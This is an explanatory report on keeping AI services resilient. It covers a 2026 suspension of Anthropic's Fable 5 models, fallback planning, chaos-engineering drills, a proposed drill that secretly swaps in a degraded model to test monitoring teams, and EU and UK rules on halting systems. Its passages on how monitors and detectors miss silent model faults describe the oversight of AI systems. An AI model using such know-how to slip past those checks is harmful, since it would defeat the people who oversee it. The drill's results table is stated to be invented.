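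The government had ordered a restriction on some users, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A developer can use the milder corrections only if it has already built the tools for them.

The shutdown also took hours, which would be far too slow for a fault that was harming users. Willison (2026) ran a script that repeatedly called Fable 5, and his access ended at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, Ashish Tandon, head of the security company Indusface, described the technology as "revoked inside ninety minutes". Some customers may have lost access that early, but Willison still had it, so the full withdrawal took much longer. If a model handled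 100 million conversations a day, about 19 million would take place in four hours and 38 minutes.

According to AI Central's *Grounded*, applications that requested Fable 5 by name got a "not found" error instead of an answer. The error directed them to Claude Opus 4.8, which was still running. *Claude Fable 5 went offline in 72 hours*, a guide for developers, advised changing the model name in the software, because retries and longer time-outs could not help. The guide said quality should be similar for most uses, since Fable 5 already sent flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Software that could switch to Opus automatically would have had little interruption.

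Customers who switched to an older fallback model could have seen their requests fail again. Claude Marketplaces (2026) noted that Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were due to retire on 15 June, after which requests for them would also fail. An operator therefore needs to check a fallback's retirement date as well as its quality.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored both models the next day. Harvey (2026) reported in *Fable 5 Is Back, and Developers Are Stress-Testing It* that Fable 5 returned with new guardrails and limited access, and that developers had mixed reactions.

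The episode was a mild test of the dependence objection. Anthropic said hundreds of millions of people used Fable 5, but they had had only three days to build anything around it, and a close substitute from the same company was still available. Business Standard reported that developers and companies in India had only recently begun experimenting with the models. Withdrawing a model after a year of use, or all of a company's models at once, would disrupt far more work. Even this withdrawal may have reduced safety, because the vetted organisations that lost access to Mythos 5 for 19 days included operators of critical infrastructure.

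## How are failover and recovery tested, and what do the rules require?

A standby or a halt control can stop working long before anyone needs it. Users complain within minutes when the main system breaks, but nobody notices a broken standby because nobody is using it. A password may expire, a quota may fall behind the growth in traffic, or a provider may retire the fallback model. Suppose a standby has a 2% chance of breaking each week. After a year without a test, it has only a 35% chance of working. If engineers test and repair it every four weeks, that chance never falls below 92%.

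### Breaking things on purpose

The most direct test is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a failure and watch what happens. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how Netflix does this in its live service. A program called Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers, but only during working hours, when engineers can respond. About once a month, another exercise simulates the loss of an entire Amazon region.

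Each experiment starts with a hypothesis about something users care about. Netflix, for example, counts how many videos start playing each second. To test whether viewers can do without the bookmark service, which remembers where they stopped watching, engineers could split a small percentage of users into two groups and make every bookmark request fail for one of them. Their hypothesis would be that both groups will start videos at about the same rate. If the rates clearly differed, the engineers would have found a weakness to repair.

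Running an experiment on few users limits its "blast radius", which *Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker* (2019) defines as the seriousness of the experiment's effects. Engineers also need a condition for aborting the experiment. Netflix may end one early if response times or other detailed measures look wrong, even while videos still start normally. Engineers rerun the experiment after a repair and keep repeating it, because each later change to the system makes the old result less reliable.

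Netflix can't switch off an Amazon region, so it redirects users away from one as if it had failed. This tests whether the other regions can carry the load. But because the region is still running, the test may miss other regions' hidden dependence on it, like the one that cut off some Redshift users in every region when Amazon's Virginia region failed in 2025.

Google's disaster exercises, which began in 2006 according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*, test people as well as machines. Communications of the ACM's *Weathering the Unexpected* describes a simulated earthquake near the company's headquarters. Engineers took down a data centre, and some teams moved their services to their own workstations. That failed because the exercise had also disconnected the headquarters. Staff in other offices were supposed to receive the alerts, but redirecting them required a system that was down. A system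 for approving business decisions failed over correctly, but everyone authorised to approve them was in the disconnected office.

The emergency communications plan failed too. In the first exercise, only one person found the plan and joined the right conference call. In the next exercise, more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40.

Google requires each test to have a review and a plan for reversing it, and experts in a command centre watch every test. A team can exempt a service from a test if it already knows the service will fail, but not if it expects the service to pass. Some exercises have still caused accidental outages and lost revenue.

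### A drill for a model that gives worse answers

An operator can adapt these methods to silent model failures by secretly replacing a small share of answers with those of a degraded model. The operator should do this in a test environment, because worse medical advice could harm a user, while losing a bookmark does little harm to a Netflix viewer.

The operator replays recorded conversations through a copy of the serving stack, with the usual monitors, staff and rollback tools. Someone outside the monitoring team chooses a random starting time and replaces 5% of the answers with answers from an older or heavily compressed model. A log that the monitoring team can't see records every replacement. Some runs contain no replacements, so the team can't assume that a fault is present, and any alarm in those runs is a false alarm.

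The hypothesis might be that the team will notice within 12 hours and restore the correct model within another hour. The run ends after 24 hours, or immediately if a replaced answer reaches a real user or if the staff must handle a real incident. The table shows invented results from 20 runs with replacements and 20 without.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detection | Median time from the first replaced answer to the alarm | 9 hours |
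| Share caught | Runs with replacements in which the team raised the alarm | 14 of 20 |
| False alarms | Runs without replacements in which the team raised the alarm | 2 of 20 |
| Time to rollback | Median time from the alarm to the last replaced answer | 1 hour |

The median time to detection has to include the six missed runs, counted as longer than 24 hours, because leaving them out would make the team look faster than it was. The share caught is a rough estimate of detection coverage, since 14 out of 20 is consistent with a true figure anywhere from 46% to 88%. Two false alarms in 20 day-long runs would mean about three a month in the live service.

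The times also show that faster detection would help more than faster rollback. In a live service that gave a million answers a day, a fault like this would affect about 21,000 answers over the ten hours. Halving the time to detection would reduce that number by about 9,400, and halving the time to rollback would reduce it by about 1,000.

After improving a monitor, the operator should repeat the drill with a different fault, such as an outdated system prompt or a filter that approves everything, because the team may have learned to recognise only the degraded model used in the earlier drill.

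### What researchers have found by planting faults

In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) simulated hardware errors in three open models by flipping one bit in each run. Averaged over the models, accuracy fell by up to about five percentage points, depending on the task. The timing of the error also mattered. On a set of yes-or-no questions, errors during the first token of the answer lowered accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5%, while later errors had no effect because the first token had already settled the answer. A drill that introduced only late errors and graded only yes-or-no answers would wrongly suggest that the errors were harmless.

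Faults can also arise between AI agents. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disrupted messages within teams of agents, for example by losing or damaging them. Of the 15,882 faults that reached their targets, 80.2% ended in a failed task. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble, but the share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. Switching to another model rescued at most 4.5% of the failed tasks, while switching to a flatter arrangement of agents rescued 19% to 27%, mainly because agents could then get the missing information by another route.

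*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested whether detectors could catch changes that the researchers planted in long series of tasks. No detector reliably caught the changes in time without raising false alarms when the difficulty was steady. In ordinary conversations, accuracy fell within the first 20 turns, before a detector had a period of healthy performance to compare against. The failing models' replies became more alike and stayed coherent, so a detector that watched for falling coherence would have missed the problem.

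Planted faults may also differ from real ones. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) therefore models its faults on incidents from 1,774 public code repositories for MCP, a standard way to connect models to tools. The paper still recommends using these faults to stress-test systems, not to certify them, because people report some kinds of incident more than others.

Results can differ even between two versions of the same planted fault. *API-TAIL* never detected the older release when the developer's own platform served it, but detected it in 69% of trials when another host did. A drill that used only the other host's copy would not have shown that the monitor missed the developer's copy.

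A test environment also has no users to report problems, and user reports were essential in the Anthropic and OpenAI investigations of 2025. On the other hand, staff who know that drills take place may watch more closely than usual, so passing a drill is weak evidence that the team would catch a real fault. Failing one is stronger evidence of a problem, since a team that misses a crude fault will probably miss subtler ones.

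### How many failures to allow

Drills measure how well an operator responds to failures, but the operator also has to decide how many failures are acceptable. Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives* defines a service-level objective as a performance target for a service, which also sets the service's error budget.

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day and aims for 99.9% of them to succeed over 30 days, which gives it a budget of 300,000 failed requests. A total outage of 12 minutes uses about 83,000, or 28% of the budget. A fault that makes 1% of requests fail uses up the whole budget in three days.

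An operator could set a similar objective for answer quality, such as 99% acceptable answers, but it would need a reliable way to count the bad ones. Take the grader described earlier, which catches 80% of bad answers and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. The operator can correct for those errors:

Share of bad answers = (share flagged − 5%) / (80% − 5%)

If 1% of answers are bad, the formula correctly gives 1%. If users then start asking about new subjects and the grader wrongly flags 5.5% of good answers, the formula gives 1.7%, and the service appears to have far exceeded its budget even though its answers are no worse. A quality budget can work for common, mild faults if people regularly recheck a sample of the grader's decisions.

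Error budgets are a poor fit for rare, severe harm. At 10 million answers a day, an objective of 99.999% safe answers would allow 100 dangerous ones a day, or 3,000 a month. If only 1,000 had occurred by the end of the month, developers would still have room in the budget for a risky new feature. Treynor Sloss, who founded site reliability engineering at Google, and co-author Falzone argue in *The Evolution of SRE at Google* (2024) that some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, need an error budget of zero.

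Testing can't confirm that the true rate is zero, just as it can't confirm the tiny failure rates claimed for life-critical software. A zero budget is more useful as a rule that any confirmed case stops new releases until engineers have investigated it.

Google also looks for hazard states, conditions that could lead to a loss if circumstances turned bad. In 2021 a program that trims unused computing quotas received wrong figures and scheduled a drastic cut for a critical service. Google delayed the cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but the system sent no alert, and the cut caused a significant outage. For an AI service, hazard states could include a filter that has stopped checking requests or a standby that failed its last drill. Before anyone is harmed, an operator can count these states and limit how long they last.

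### What the law requires

Three sets of EU and UK rules relate to backup, recovery and the power to stop a system. They apply to different companies, and only some of their provisions are binding.

| Rules | Binding duties | Guidance or choice | Start date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | High-risk systems must be resilient, and people must be able to stop them | Backup plans are one possible method | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
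| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Financial firms must test their systems, plan exits from key suppliers and assess concentration | Firms can suit their methods to their size and risks | January 2025 |
| UK regime for critical third parties | Designated suppliers must manage risks, run tests and report incidents | A supervisory statement explains how to comply | 13 July 2026 for the first four suppliers |

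Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans, but the article doesn't require every provider to have a backup. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can halt them in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The Act largely leaves the details of this control to the provider.

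The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the two current compliance dates. The earlier date covers uses such as hiring, credit decisions and critical infrastructure, and the later one AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates won't move if the technical standards are late again. A system already on the market by its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission's guidelines on these articles will help companies interpret their duties but won't add new ones.

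DORA already applies to banks, insurers and most other financial firms. All but the smallest must test the systems behind their critical functions at least once a year. They also need a plan for leaving any supplier of those functions without disrupting their business. Before signing a contract, they must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether they already depend on it too much. A bank that builds a critical service on one company's AI model therefore has to plan for losing access to that model. Regulators can also oversee the most important suppliers directly, and Escode's *The UK Critical Third Party (CTP) Regime* reports that the EU has published its first list of them.

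The first four suppliers designated as critical third parties in the UK are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The PRA (2024), Britain's banking regulator, and two other authorities published binding rules that cover scenario testing, incident-handling exercises and self-assessment. According to PwC's *Regulators set out final rules for critical third parties*, suppliers must test changes before introducing them and, within 12 months of designation, document everything that supports their critical services.

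The oversight covers only the resilience of services that these suppliers provide to UK financial firms. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, so a bank that uses their models directly must rely on its own checks and contingency plans. For example, it would need to find out whether its main and backup models run in the same data centre, as Claude and Grok may have done on 3 September.
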